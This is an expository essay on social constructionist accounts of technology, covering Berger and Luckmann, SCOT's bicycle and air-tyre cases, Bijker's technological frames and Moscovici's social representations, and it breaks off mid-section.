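# Social Constructionist Accounts of How New Technologies Are Accepted and Understood

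## What it means to say that a technology is socially constructed

Social constructionism is the view that people create and maintain their understanding of what things are by interacting with one another. Sociologists first developed it to explain institutions such as law and money. In the 1980s, some of them applied it to technology, where it is usually called "constructivism". They wanted to know why some inventions spread while others vanish, and why people who use the same device can have different ideas of what it is.

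A recent statement of the view comes from research on explainable AI (XAI), which aims to make the workings or outputs of AI systems understandable to people. According to *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023), social constructionist approaches hold that the acceptance, adoption and understanding of a new technology depend heavily on meaning that people build together when they interact. On this view, membership of a group, by gender, class, race, age or economic position, plays a key part because it determines which features of the technology matter to someone at all.

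The thesis appears in the closing pages of a paper by Buschmeier and colleagues, whose own model of understanding leaves society out. The model divides understanding into comprehension (knowing that something is so) and "enabledness" (knowing how to do something), and it treats both as states of an individual mind. They acknowledge that they have neglected the social side, and they report no test of it. Their sentence summarizes a tradition, so its support depends on what that tradition has established.

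### The sociology behind the thesis

The tradition takes its name from Berger and Luckmann's *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), which describes social life as three simultaneous processes. In externalisation, people act on the world and build a social order that their biology does not supply. In objectivation, they come to experience the things they have made as plain facts. In internalisation, they take those facts back into their own minds, above all while growing up.

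A doorbell can illustrate this process. Suppose two neighbours keep walking in on each other at bad moments. They hang up two old cowbells, and each gets into the habit of ringing and waiting. This is externalisation, since nothing in nature required them to do it. Soon each expects it of the other, and then of anyone in the same position, so that visitors ring and residents come to the door. Berger and Luckmann use the term "institution" for this kind of shared expectation that a certain type of person will perform a certain type of act. While only the two neighbours share the arrangement, it stays transparent to them, because they remember inventing it and could easily drop it.

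The children who then grow up in the two houses never saw the doorbell invented, so to them it is simply a doorbell, just as the door is a door. In Berger and Luckmann's phrases, the parents' "There we go again" becomes "This is how these things are done", and the parents come to believe it more firmly themselves by repeating it. The arrangement now seems as solid as a fact, which is objectivation, although the metal is the same as it was on the cow. A child who feels rude when she walks in without ringing has internalised the arrangement.

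Two details of this account bear on technology. The custom shapes what people do even before anyone is punished for breaking it, because most people never consider doing otherwise. Unlike the founders, latecomers have to learn what the bell is, much as they would learn about the weather. Most people who meet a technology are latecomers in this sense.

Berger and Luckmann explain how a meaning becomes fixed over years. The usual source for what happens in a single encounter is Blumer's *Symbolic Interactionism* (1969), which rests on three premises. First, people act toward things on the basis of what those things mean to them. Second, they get these meanings from social interaction, particularly from how others act toward them in relation to the thing. A newcomer who walks in without ringing, for example, learns what the bell is for from the faces of the people inside. Third, people select,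 check, suspend and rework meanings to suit the situation rather than applying them mechanically, so a ring that would be ordinary at noon is alarming at three in the morning.

Blumer argued against two other accounts of where meaning comes from. In the first, meaning is part of the thing itself, so a chair is simply a chair and people need only recognise it. In the second, an individual's psyche adds the meaning out of sensations, memories and attitudes. He expected few scholars to dispute the premise that people act on meanings, and he thought the distinctive part of his position was its premise about where meanings come from. A survey which finds that people use the devices they think well of therefore supports the uncontroversial premise but doesn't show where their good opinion came from.

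Social constructionists usually explain how meanings have effects with the Thomas theorem, named after the American sociologist W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, then they are real in their consequences." (Some credit the line to his collaborator and later wife, Dorothy Swaine Thomas, but Andrew Abbott, in the American Sociological Association's *William I. Thomas*, finds the wording in work that Thomas did before he met her.) The standard illustration is a bank run, in which customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, all withdraw their money, and so cause it to fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) repeats this example in discussing AI.

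The customers' belief in this example had real consequences, but it was still false when they formed it. A bank is also an unusually favourable case for the theorem, since its survival depends on what its customers do. Drivers who distrust a bridge may stop using it, but their distrust does not make it fall down. For technology, then, the theorem applies readily to whether people use a thing. It applies to whether the thing works only where working depends on other people's use, as with a telephone network, which cannot connect anyone if nobody joins.

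### What constructionists were arguing against

Social constructionists argued mainly against technological determinism. Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Social Construction of Technology* divides it into two tenets. The first is that technology develops independently of society, following either scientific discovery or a logic of its own. The second is that a technology, once adopted, has powerful effects on the character of society. For example, the historian Lynn White argued that feudal society evolved from the invention of the stirrup, and the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that no society can have nuclear power without hierarchical organisation.

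Constructionists reject the tenet that technology develops independently of society. They accept that technology shapes society, but add that society also shapes technology. Evidence that a device transformed people's lives therefore does not count against their view, and neither does the fact that later inventions build on earlier ones. They agree that computers needed electricity and transistors, for example, and deny only that the sequence of inventions had to follow a single path.

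The dispute over technological determinism continues. Jedlička sees determinism in recent scenarios in which AI gradually takes control of the economy, culture and the state from humans. He argues that these scenarios leave out how people will interpret what is happening to them, and therefore how they might organise against it. He does credit determinism with keeping hard physical and energy limits in view.

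Social constructionists also rejected the common idea that the best design wins. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the founding paper of the social construction of technology (SCOT) approach, Pinch and Bijker (1984) complained that historians treated an artefact's success as if it needed no explanation. They cited a count showing that only nine articles in 25 volumes of the journal *Technology and Culture* dealt with failed innovations. Leaving out the failures makes the past look like orderly progress toward the present.

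Pinch and Bijker use the example of Bakelite, an early synthetic plastic. Many histories attribute its success to its technical properties. But for about ten years after the process was published in 1909, hardly anyone recognized how useful the resin would be, and the market for synthetic plastics worsened during the First World War. In 1918, sellers dumped war stocks of phenol, an ingredient of Bakelite, which allowed its price to stay low enough to compete with celluloid. Pinch and Bijker leave open whether Bakelite would have become prominent without that accident. The case is strong evidence against the idea that technical merit is enough for a technology to succeed. It is much weaker evidence that success depends on the meanings people give a technology, because what changed in 1918 was a price, which economics can explain without sociology.

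David Bloor's "strong programme" in the sociology of science asked sociologists to be impartial between true and false beliefs and to explain both by the same kinds of cause, a rule known as symmetry. X-rays exist, and N-rays, which some physicists reported in the early 1900s, do not. Under Bloor's rule, a sociologist may not explain belief in X-rays by their existence and belief in N-rays by ambition or wishful thinking. Pinch and Bijker applied the rule to artefacts, with the bicycle as their test case. A historian may not explain the winning design's success by the fact that it worked and the losing designs' failure by prejudice or bad luck, because the judgement that a design "works" also needs explaining.

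This rule can be followed in a modest or a demanding way, and the difference affects all of SCOT's conclusions. The modest version guards against hindsight and allows for material causes, as long as the historian looks for them in failures as well as successes. Actor-network theory, the approach of Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law, treats natural forces and technical devices as possible causes alongside people.

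In *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, Brey describes a demanding version of the claim that a technology is socially constructed, and he finds it in the social construction of technology (SCOT) approach. In this version, the analyst makes no claims about an artefact's real properties, and so can never cite them to explain why it sold. Its defenders argue that analysts have no independent access to the world, and they conjecture that the world plays little or no part in settling disputes about technology. This conjecture is empirical, and a method that excludes material causes before the research starts cannot supply evidence for it.

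### Three claims under one name

The philosopher Ian Hacking clarifies claims of social construction by asking what exactly people are supposed to have constructed. In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), he takes the core of any such claim to be that some X need not have existed, or need not be as it is. He adds that the claim is worth making only where people take X for granted. Many who use the phrase also argue that X is bad and that the world would be better without it, but the thesis does not require this, and the claims about technology below do not include it.

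Hacking also separates objects, meaning things in the world such as children, rent and rocks, from ideas, which include concepts and classifications. His example is a book on the social construction of women refugees. The book is about the classification "woman refugee", together with the lawyers, hearings and paperwork that go with it, all of which could have been different. Nobody doubts that social events drove these women from their homes, so that point needs no argument. The classification also affects the women it covers, since a woman who hopes to stay in Canada has to learn what a woman refugee is expected to be like, and she may become that kind of person.

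To have any content, the claim that a technology is socially constructed has to contradict something people take for granted. Saying that people make telephones doesn't do this, because everyone knows it. Elder-Vass, in *The Reality of Social Construction*, gives the example of builders who talk to one another while they put up a house, and he sets it aside as a trivial case of construction because the word adds nothing to what everybody already knew. People tend to assume that a familiar technology's design had to come out roughly as it did, that the technology caught on because it was good, and that anyone who looks at it can see what it is. Constructionists can deny each of these assumptions, and each denial has a moderate and a strong version.

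| Claim | Moderate version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| **Design:** groups shape the artefact | Interests, money and rules select among designs that would work | The artefact's own properties have no place in explaining why one design won |
| **Acceptance:** shared meaning drives uptake | Meaning is one cause of uptake, beside price and performance | Meaning decides uptake, and good performance is itself a group's verdict |
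| **Understanding:** people come to grasp a technology in interaction | People learn what a thing is through others, and can get it wrong | Understanding is whatever the parties come to agree on |

The moderate column follows a distinction that Elder-Vass draws. Realists and moderate constructionists hold that people can construct only what depends on how they think about it. For example, if everyone stopped believing that money could buy things, the notes and coins would still exist but would no longer be money. Radical constructionists reject this limit or extend it to include things that a realist would leave out. Brey's classification of technology studies is roughly parallel. He counts SCOT as strong and social shaping studies, which allow non-social factors a role, as "mild." The classic sources are moderate. Hacking and Elder-Vass both point out that Berger and Luckmann, despite their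 sweeping title, were writing about social reality and people's experience of it and never claimed that everything is a construct, so their work doesn't support the strong versions.

The three claims are also independent of one another, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others. When a government sets safety and emission standards, car makers have to design within them, as Johnson notes. The design claim then holds even if most buyers have never heard of the standards and attach no meaning to them. Acceptance can depend on cost, as it seems to have done with Bakelite. A person may learn from her neighbours how a nuclear plant works and then campaign against it, while millions of people happily use devices they barely understand. This independence is a difficulty for the thesis that Buschmeier and colleagues summarise, which covers acceptance, adoption and understanding in a single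 clause. The research that made constructionism influential in technology studies consists mostly of historical cases of innovation and technical change. These cases bear most directly on design, which the thesis leaves out.

Buschmeier and colleagues can hold only the moderate version, at least about understanding. They distinguish subjective understanding, which is how well people think they have followed an explanation, from objective understanding, which is how well they have actually followed it, and they expect the two to diverge. Suppose the bank customer says she now sees why the system refused her loan, and the system registers her as satisfied. If she cannot predict which change to her application would reverse the decision, she has misunderstood it, even if she and the system agree that she understands. That conclusion is compatible with the moderate version but not the strong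 one. The moderate version still leaves open how much understanding depends on interaction. Their phrase "highly dependent" could mean that interaction supplies nearly all of a person's understanding of a technology, or only that it adds something to what she could have worked out alone.

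## How groups give one artefact several meanings, and how one meaning wins

SCOT is the fullest attempt to show how a shared meaning becomes part of an artefact's design. It is a procedure as much as a theory. The analyst finds the groups for whom an artefact means something, lists the problem each group sees in it and the solutions on offer, and then traces how the groups stop disagreeing. Pinch and Bijker demonstrated the procedure on the bicycle in 1984, and much of the later work in SCOT either extends that case or challenges it.

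### From groups to problems to solutions

Pinch and Bijker describe the development of an artefact as an alternation of variation and selection, in which makers put out several versions and some survive. Bicycle designs such as the Xtraordinary (1878) and the Facile (1879) kept the layout of the high-wheeled Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing, but tried to make it safer. Manufacturers sold some of these "safety ordinaries" commercially in the 1880s, while Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879, a low machine with a chain to the rear wheel, failed on the market. Yet the usual story runs in a single line from the Ordinary through the Bicyclette to the modern bicycle, and the other designs appear in it only as amusing mistakes. According to *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, all the rival machines had an equal claim to the name, and SCOT has to explain how one of them came to be "the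 bicycle".

The analyst first identifies the relevant social groups. A group consists of people who attach the same meanings to the artefact, whether they belong to an organisation, such as an army or a company, or have never met. To find the groups, the analyst asks whether the artefact has any meaning for the people in question, so even people who would never buy one can count. The Reverend L. Meadows White, a touring cyclist, wrote that people had thrown stones at him, thrust sticks into his wheels and hurled caps into the machinery, especially when he rode through a village just after school. Pinch and Bijker count these "anti-cyclists" as a relevant group.

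The analyst then asks whether everyone in a provisional group sees the artefact the same way, and splits the group if they don't. Pinch and Bijker separate women cyclists from other cyclists for this reason, but they doubt that it would be useful to separate women from other users of fluorescent lamps. The grouping therefore depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. Because shared meaning defines a group, the analyst cannot discover that its members share one. The procedure produces a finding only later, if the different meanings turn out to have led to different outcomes.

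SCOT links an artefact's meaning to its design through the idea of a problem, and a feature is a problem only if some group has trouble with it. Groups can want incompatible things, such as speed and safety. Makers can also offer competing solutions to the same problem, and such conflicts have often ended in patent suits. Solutions can be social as well as technical. If it is considered indecent for a woman to ride a high-wheeler in a skirt, engineers can change the machine, or people can come to accept women in trousers.

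Pinch and Bijker took the notion of interpretive flexibility from the sociology of science, where it means that the evidence itself leaves room for more than one reading. In 1975 the physicist Henry Hill reported that the Sun was oscillating at several frequencies. By 1978 six other groups had looked for oscillations at those frequencies and found none. Hill argued that comparing their techniques with his required incorrect assumptions about the Sun's visible surface. He did not accuse them of bad measurements. For a sociologist, this dispute shows interpretive flexibility, even though most solar physicists were concluding that Hill's oscillations did not exist.

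The sociologist Michael Mulkay remarked that it is easy to show that a television means different things in different settings, but much harder to show that what counts as a *working* television also varies. Pinch and Bijker accept this challenge. They say their account involves the content of the artefact, because different interpretations lead, through different chains of problems and solutions, to physically different machines.

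### The high-wheeler and the air tyre

On an Ordinary the pedals turned the front wheel directly, so each turn moved the bicycle forward by the wheel's circumference, about 4.5 metres for a 56-inch wheel and 3.4 metres for a 42-inch wheel. At sixty turns a minute, those distances give speeds of about 16 and 12 kilometres an hour. A rider who wanted to go faster without pedalling faster needed a bigger wheel and legs long enough to reach the pedals.

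The riders who wanted more speed were professional men, clerks, schoolmasters and dons, "young men of means and nerve" in a phrase that Pinch and Bijker quote. They used the machine for sport, and the *Daily Telegraph* praised cycling as a healthy and manly pursuit without mentioning its use for transport. Herlihy writes in *Bicycle* that the machine's prohibitive price and intimidating shape betrayed the earlier hope of a "people's nag". Makers built larger and larger front wheels for these riders. The line continued until at least 1892, when the Rudge Ordinary appeared with a 56-inch wheel and air tyres.

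According to Pinch and Bijker, women and elderly men saw the same high-wheeled bicycle as dangerous. The rider sat almost directly above the centre of the front wheel, so if the wheel hit a brick, he usually went over the handlebar. To make the machine safer, some designers lowered the front wheel, moved the saddle back and sloped the fork, or put the small wheel in front. The Xtraordinary and the Bicyclette resulted from these efforts. Respectable opinion also allowed women tricycles but not bicycles. In 1885 a magazine columnist assured a young lady that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church on Sunday. By 1890 a reviewer at the Stanley Exhibition, an annual cycle show, was struck by how many low-wheeled "safeties" makers had adapted for ladies.

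Pinch and Bijker conclude that the high-wheeler was two artefacts, a "macho machine", which led to higher wheels, and an "unsafe machine", which led to lower ones. This is the strongest part of their case because it meets Mulkay's challenge by showing that different meanings led to different hardware.

Their evidence about who held which meaning is thinner. The passage they quote on the danger of the high-wheeler comes from a man who says he had once been an enthusiastic rider. So at least one member of the sporting group knew that hitting a brick was dangerous. The groups seem to have agreed about how the machine behaved but disagreed about whether that behaviour ruled it out, and for some of the young men the risk may have been part of the attraction. This flexibility in what people want from a machine is weaker than the flexibility in Hill's case, where the parties disagreed about what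 was there.

The air tyre is a second example. The new safety bicycles had small wheels, which shook the rider badly even on good roads, and nearly every exhibitor of these machines had some device to reduce vibration, usually springs in the frame, saddle or steering bar. For John Boyd Dunlop, who patented his tyre in 1888, and for its other champions, the air tyre was another remedy for vibration. Most engineers thought it a monstrosity. One reviewer, who admitted that he had not tried the tyres, predicted that they would be hard to keep inflated and would slip on muddy roads, and thought their ugliness alone would keep them out of general use. Passers-by laughed at the "sausage tyre". The sporting cyclists on their high-wheelers did not suffer from vibration, so for them the tyre solved no problem.

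### Two ways to end a dispute

Closure in technology happens when an artefact settles into a stable form and the problems around it disappear. Pinch and Bijker stress that these problems need not be solved in the ordinary sense, as long as the groups *see* them as solved, and describe two ways this can happen.

In rhetorical closure, an argument ends the debate for people at large even though specialists can see its gaps. One scientific example is a dispute about the shape of the Sun. In 1967 Robert Dicke, a physicist at Princeton, claimed that the Sun was wider across its equator than from pole to pole. A flattened Sun would account for some of the slow drift in Mercury's orbit. Physicists regarded Einstein's explanation of that drift as one of the great successes of his theory of gravity, so Dicke's claim would leave room for a rival theory. By 1974 eighteen major theoretical papers had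 challenged Dicke. Then Hill, who later reported the oscillations, made a new measurement that contradicted him. From then on physicists cited Hill's result whenever the question came up, and nobody explored the loopholes in his experiment.

The technological example is an advertisement for the Facile bicycle. The sellers asked cyclists why they would risk "limbs and lives on high Machines" when a Facile with a 40-inch or 42-inch wheel offered the same advantages with "almost absolute safety". Pinch and Bijker treat this as an attempt to close the safety controversy around the high-wheeler just by declaring the Facile safe, since engineers knew that it still had a tall wheel and seated the rider well forward.

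The example doesn't quite fit rhetorical closure. The sellers told readers that high machines were dangerous in order to sell them a lower one, which kept the controversy going. Pinch and Bijker give no sign that readers believed the claim, and they say it was only an attempt at closure. The dispute over safety ended only when low-wheeled machines replaced high ones. So there is a persuasive case of rhetorical closure in physics but, in the founding paper of SCOT, no completed case in technology.

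The second mechanism, closure by redefinition of the problem, has a much better example in the air tyre. The crowd at the track laughed derisively at a racing bicycle fitted with air tyres, then fell silent as it outpaced every rival. Handicappers soon had to give the high-wheelers a head start. The tyre was still a remedy for vibration, but it had also become a solution to a different problem, how to go fast, which sporting cyclists cared about. This won over both the sporting riders and the public who had laughed at it. Pinch and Bijker don't explain how the engineers, their third group of opponents, came to accept the tyre.

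The race records fit this story fairly well. The National Cyclists' Union, which ran the British amateur championships, first held championships for safety bicycles in 1889. In 1890 R. J. Mecredy won all of them on air tyres. F. J. Osmond won all the high-wheeler championships that year, but by 1892 hardly anyone entered them, and the Union dropped them in 1893.

The riders' aims explain why speed at the track could persuade them when comfort could not. But the tyre also had to be fast. If it had lost, people would presumably have kept laughing at it, and it could not have been redefined as a way to go faster. The example therefore supports the moderate claim that a group's aims determine which property of a thing counts. It is awkward for the strong version of SCOT, which forbids historians to cite that property when explaining the outcome.

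Closure is also a matter of degree, and Pinch and Bijker propose a way to measure it. Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar had noticed that scientists drop qualifications as a fact becomes secure: "the experiments claim to show the existence of X" becomes "the experiments show the existence of X", and finally "X exists". Descriptions of artefacts change in a similar way. In 1879 people saw a wide range of bicycles and tricycles, including Lawson's crocodile-like machine. By 1898 "safety bicycle" meant a machine with low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres, and nobody needed to spell out those features. By this measure, the safety bicycle took nineteen years to invent, whereas a conventional history would date it to 1884. Pinch and Bijker acknowledge that the measure is flawed because the amount of detail a writer gives also depends on the occasion. A patent will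 contain more detail than a handbook, however settled the artefact is.

### Frames, and how far inside them people stand

The 1984 procedure says what each group thinks of an artefact but not why it thinks so, or why some people escape the view that everyone around them holds. Bijker tried to fill the gap with the concept of a technological frame, which he set out most fully in *Of Bicycles, Bakelites, and Bulbs* (1995). A frame contains the goals that a group pursues, the problems it regards as central, its usual strategies for solving them, the theories and tacit skills it relies on, its tests, and the artefacts it holds up as models. Bijker places the frame in the dealings between people and not in anyone's head. A newcomer to a trade picks it up by working with others on actual things. (Students of organisations later gave the term a more psychological meaning and took it into firms.)

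People belong to a frame to different degrees, which Bijker calls their inclusion in it. Someone with high inclusion thinks and works largely in the frame's terms, while someone with low inclusion uses it now and then or belongs mainly to another frame.

Bijker's best illustration is the invention of Bakelite. Chemists had known for decades that phenol and formaldehyde react to form a hard mass that nothing would dissolve. Celluloid chemists made their own plastic by softening a material with a solvent and then shaping it, so they looked for a solvent here too and saw the insoluble mass as a failure. Leo Baekeland, who had made his money in photographic paper and had worked in electrochemistry, also began by looking for solvents, but then used heat and pressure to control the reaction itself, so that the material took its final shape as it hardened. Bijker explains the difference partly by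 Baekeland's limited inclusion in the celluloid chemists' frame. He knew their methods well enough to work on their problem, but was not so committed to them that he had to solve it their way.

Where no group has a dominant frame, as in the early days of the bicycle, Bijker expects many very different designs. Where one frame dominates, he expects insiders mostly to refine what exists, while radical departures tend to come from people with low inclusion in that frame. Where two powerful groups each have an established frame, he expects them to settle on something that protects both groups' investments.

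Inclusion also affects how rigid a finished artefact seems. To a person with low inclusion, the only choice seems to be whether to use it. A driver who knows nothing about engines can use the car or walk, and when it breaks down she can only call someone. A mechanic sees dozens of things to adjust, but he also finds it harder to imagine getting about without a car. Understanding a technology therefore involves more than knowing what it is, because two people can agree entirely on that while one of them sees far more in it.

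Historians usually reconstruct frames from the same events they want to explain, which makes the idea hard to test. For example, they judge how deeply a chemist was included in the celluloid frame by whether he kept trying solvents. A test would have to assess inclusion from other evidence, such as training and past work, before looking at what each person invented. Baekeland's earlier career supplies some evidence of this kind, but only for one man. *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'* reports fieldwork on information technology in which people in the community under study kept bringing up resources, and access to resources had helped some of them become leaders. How far a person can shape a shared frame may therefore depend on the resources he controls as well as on how deeply he is included in it.

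### Meanings that change after the sale

In the bicycle case, most of the argument takes place before the standard machine exists. In Bijker's study of fluorescent lighting, a chapter in *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (edited by Bijker and Law, 1992), it comes later. The chapter's thesis, given in its subtitle, is that the artefact was "invented in its diffusion stage".

General Electric and Westinghouse put the fluorescent lamp on the American market in 1938. They presented it as a lamp for coloured light, to be used in decoration and display, and not as a rival to the ordinary bulb. But the tube gave far more light per watt than a filament, and white versions shown at the 1939 world's fairs made people think of general lighting. This alarmed the electricity companies, which had long worked closely with the lamp makers, because a lamp that needed less current to light a shop would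 reduce their sales.

The two sides met in the spring of 1939 at Nela Park, General Electric's lamp headquarters in Ohio. They agreed that the makers would promote the lamp as a way to get much brighter rooms, not as a way to save electricity. Bijker concludes that they designed a new artefact, the high-intensity daylight lamp, at a conference table rather than a drawing board.

The power a room's lighting uses equals the light the room receives divided by the efficiency of its lamps. If a new lamp is twice as efficient, the owner can keep the same light and halve the power, or keep the same power and double the light. The dispute at Nela Park was over whether to hold the light or the power fixed, not over the lamp's efficiency, and each choice gave customers a different idea of what the lamp was for.

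Bijker counts the lamp for coloured light, the lamp that saves power and the lamp that brightens rooms as three artefacts, although all three work by the same physics. Calling them one artefact with three marketing plans would lose little, because the choice between them still had physical effects on the lighting of shops and offices. The case is good evidence that a product's meaning can remain open after its release, and that people other than its engineers can settle it. Two industries were also protecting their revenue, and SCOT does little to explain why they helped settle the lamp's meaning and householders did not. *The Social Construction of Technology* (2002) makes the more general criticism that the approach has offered little analysis of social structure.

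Customers had no part in the agreement at Nela Park, but they are central to *Users as Agents of Technological Change* (1996), a study of the car in the rural United States by Trevor Pinch and the historian Ronald Kline. In the first years of the twentieth century, many farmers hated cars, which frightened horses, killed livestock and tore up the roads. Some called them devil wagons, and some dug ditches across the road to stop them. By the time of Ford's Model T, farm families were buying cars in large numbers, and manufacturers and town drivers had settled on the view that a car was a machine for carrying passengers.

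Farmers found other uses for the car. They jacked up the back, ran a belt from a rear wheel, and used the engine to drive washing machines, corn shellers, saws and water pumps. They also hauled produce and pulled ploughs with it. Small firms sold kits for these purposes. Kline and Pinch connect the practice to gender as well. A competent farm man was expected to repair and adapt machinery, so men who did this to the family car confirmed a role they already had. The practice faded as farms acquired tractors, pickup trucks and electric power, and had more or less vanished by the 1950s.

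Here interpretive flexibility returned after closure, even though the factory product had not changed. This corrects the 1984 account, in which users mostly respond to what makers offer and the process ends once the groups agree. It also shows why closure so often holds. Farmers had the tools, the skill and a pressing need, and few owners of a modern appliance have all three. The engine could turn a belt whatever anyone thought of it, so the farmers were discovering a use as well as giving it a meaning.

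Rosen (2002) describes mavericks on the margins of cycling, including riders, writers, designers and engineers, who reject the conventional bicycle and its conventional uses, and who quite often influence the mainstream. The mountain bike began this way in the 1970s, when Californian riders rebuilt old balloon-tyred bicycles to race down hills.

An accident can reopen the question as well. Bijker and Law begin their book with the Cypress Structure, a double-decked stretch of motorway in Oakland that collapsed in the earthquake of October 1989. Two of the book's contributors had driven over it the day before, thinking only about which lane to take. Afterwards the public learned that the concrete pillars had vertical reinforcing rods but no spiral ones, that engineers had known this and worried about it, and that the authorities had put off strengthening the pillars for lack of money. Once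 a technology's meaning is settled, most people understand it less than those who argued over it. Closure had let drivers use the road without thinking about it, as people must to get anything done, but it had also hidden from them a decision they might have objected to.

Lee Humphreys's *Reframing Social Groups, Closure, and Stabilization in the Social Construction of Technology* (2005) reconsiders both social groups and closure. In the original procedure, an analyst can name as many groups as the sources suggest, which makes cases hard to compare. Humphreys sorts groups by their relation to the artefact into producers, advocates, users and bystanders. In the bicycle case, the cycle makers would be producers, and the schoolchildren who threw stones in Meadows White's villages would be bystanders. The scheme prompts historians to look for people whom the surviving documents barely mention.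 Bystanders are the most likely to be missed, since they neither sell the artefact nor buy it. The drawback is that the categories come from the analyst, whereas Pinch and Bijker wanted to find groups through the meanings that people themselves expressed. Women cyclists and racing cyclists are both users, but the bicycle case depends on telling them apart, so the scheme can supplement the search for meanings but cannot replace it.

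Humphreys also treats closure as provisional. Groups can settle a dispute for a while, and the artefact can go on changing in the meantime. The case of the rural car makes this view convincing, but the view also makes SCOT harder to test. If closure may be partial and temporary, almost any history will contain some closure, so saying that a technology reached it conveys little unless the historian also says among whom and for how long.

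### How much of the bicycle history stands

In *SCOT: Does It Answer?* (*Technology and Culture*, 2002), the cycling historian Nick Clayton argued that SCOT's founding and best-known case, the bicycle, was unsound as history because Pinch and Bijker had relied on poor secondary histories and got parts of the story wrong. Bijker and Pinch replied in the same issue with *SCOT Answers, Other Questions*. They accepted that some facts needed correcting but held that the corrections did not undermine the approach.

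The 1984 paper gives this defence some support, since Pinch and Bijker say that the model came from a series of case studies and that its main function is heuristic, meaning that it helps the historian notice things. But if the bicycle only illustrates the model, it cannot also be evidence that the meanings groups give an artefact drive its design. That evidence has to come from other cases, and in 1984 Pinch and Bijker described SCOT as still in its early empirical stages.

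The most important weak point in the case that is visible without new archive work concerns what the air tyre was for. Closure by redefinition requires that the tyre first meant a cure for vibration and only later meant speed. To show the first meaning, Pinch and Bijker quote Dunlop's description of the tyre as giving "increased facilities for the passage of wheeled vehicles", especially over rough ground. That could equally refer to comfort or to easier rolling. By Dunlop's own later account, he tested the idea by sending an air-tyred wheel and a solid-tyred one across his yard to see which would roll further, and the air-tyred wheel did. This test measured how easily a wheel rolls, not how much it vibrates.

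If Dunlop had ease of movement in mind from the start, then the events at the race track look less like a change in the tyre's meaning and more like doubters finding out that a claim about it was true. They found this out together, in front of a crowd, but that is ordinary learning from evidence, and a historian can describe it without saying that the problem was redefined.

The claim about the role of women and elderly men has a different weakness. Pinch and Bijker trace the low-wheeled designs of 1878 and 1879 to the point of view of these groups, but the reviewer who noticed so many safeties for ladies was writing in 1890, when such machines had been on sale for years. The review shows that makers adapted an existing design for women, but not that women's opinion of the high-wheeler produced that design. A cautious sporting rider, of the kind Pinch and Bijker quote, could have wanted a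 lower wheel just as much.

Other parts of the bicycle history do not depend on disputed motives. Several quite different machines competed in the 1880s, and Lawson's Bicyclette failed commercially despite resembling the eventual winner. Contemporaries disagreed in print about the air tyre before anyone knew how it would turn out, so hindsight did not shape that evidence. These facts refute the idea that the bicycle developed along a single line of progress, and they support the moderate claim that makers worked on the problems that particular groups brought to them.

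They leave open whether different groups would have ended up with a different bicycle. To find out, a historian would need to compare places where different groups chose among the same rival machines. The bicycle is a poor subject for this because the low machine with a chain and air tyres became the standard nearly everywhere. It may have been the better machine for almost any purpose. A few manufacturing countries may also have supplied everyone else, in which case the rest of the world got the bicycle after the dispute over its design had been settled elsewhere.

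## How publics make a strange technology familiar

Most people first hear of a new technology in a headline or a neighbour's remark, and others may expect them to have an opinion about it long before they can use it. SCOT does little to explain how they form that opinion, because the groups it describes, such as those who argued over the high-wheeled bicycle, have already seen the artefact and have problems that it solves or causes. Social psychologists have studied these early opinions, mostly in Europe and mostly about biotechnology, and some have recently turned to AI.

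### Anchoring and objectification

Serge Moscovici began this line of research with *La psychanalyse, son image et son public* (1961), which studied how psychoanalysis spread through French society and what happens to a scientific theory when non-scientists start talking about it. Scientists have procedures for deciding which claims to accept, but in everyday life people need ideas that help them find their bearings and understand one another, and they rework a theory until it does that. Moscovici called the result a social representation, a set of values, ideas, images and practices that members of a group share and use to name and classify things.

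Serge Moscovici described two operations by which a group makes something strange familiar. The first, anchoring, places the new thing in a category that people already have. Many French people, for example, understood psychoanalysis as a kind of confession, since in both cases a troubled person tells private things to someone with authority. From this comparison they knew who a psychoanalyst was and how to behave with one. But it obscured the fact that Freud's patient, unlike a penitent who confesses what he knows he has done, is unaware of the wishes that trouble him.

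Objectification, in Moscovici's sense, turns an abstract idea into a concrete image that people can talk about. In psychoanalytic theory, a complex is a cluster of partly unconscious feelings and memories, which an analyst infers from what a patient says and does. In ordinary talk it became a thing that people have, like a bad knee, so anyone could say that a shy colleague had a complex without knowing the theory. Berger and Luckmann's "objectivation" is a similar process, but it makes customs seem like facts, whereas Moscovici's objectification gives an idea a visible form.

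Moscovici found that three parts of French society responded differently to psychoanalysis. Among urban liberals, the press mostly reported news of it, with little resistance. Catholic publications made limited concessions to believers drawn to it, but marked the point where Church teaching ruled it out. Communist publications stressed that it conflicted with communism and encouraged a negative stereotype of it. Each group's existing commitments shaped what its members heard about the theory.

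Anchoring can also narrow what people think about. In *Analogies, metaphors, and wondering about the future*, Marcu, Gaspar and colleagues (2014) studied reactions to synthetic meat, which is grown from animal muscle cells. In 2012, before anyone had publicly eaten a synthetic burger, they showed a two-minute video about synthetic meat to 109 people in eighteen focus groups in Belgium, Portugal and the United Kingdom. Another 70 people left questions or comments online. Many looked for an anchor by asking whether the product looked, tasted and cost the same as ordinary meat. Others compared it to genetically modified (GM) food, called it "Frankenfood" or objected to "playing God".

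Marcu and colleagues read these comparisons as closing off discussion of what synthetic meat might be used for. The discussion stayed open when people weighed risks against benefits, or asked what would happen to farmers and their animals. But the transcripts do not establish whether the comparison or the dislike came first. Someone who disliked the idea from the start may have said "Frankenfood" to end the conversation.

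### Four steps from novelty to routine

Wagner, Kronberger and Seifert (2002) arrange these processes in a sequence in *Collective symbolic coping with new technology*. They call the sequence coping because a new technology can threaten people's ideas about what is natural, safe or proper, and symbolic because people respond by finding words and images for the threat, whether or not they can do anything else about it.

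The sequence begins with awareness, though a technology can exist for years before the public pays attention to it. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* cites a 1987 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, in which 69 per cent of Americans said they had heard or read almost nothing, or relatively little, about genetic engineering. Then a product, a scandal or a proposed law brings the technology into the news. People now need an opinion, because friends raise the subject, politicians ask for their votes and pollsters call them.

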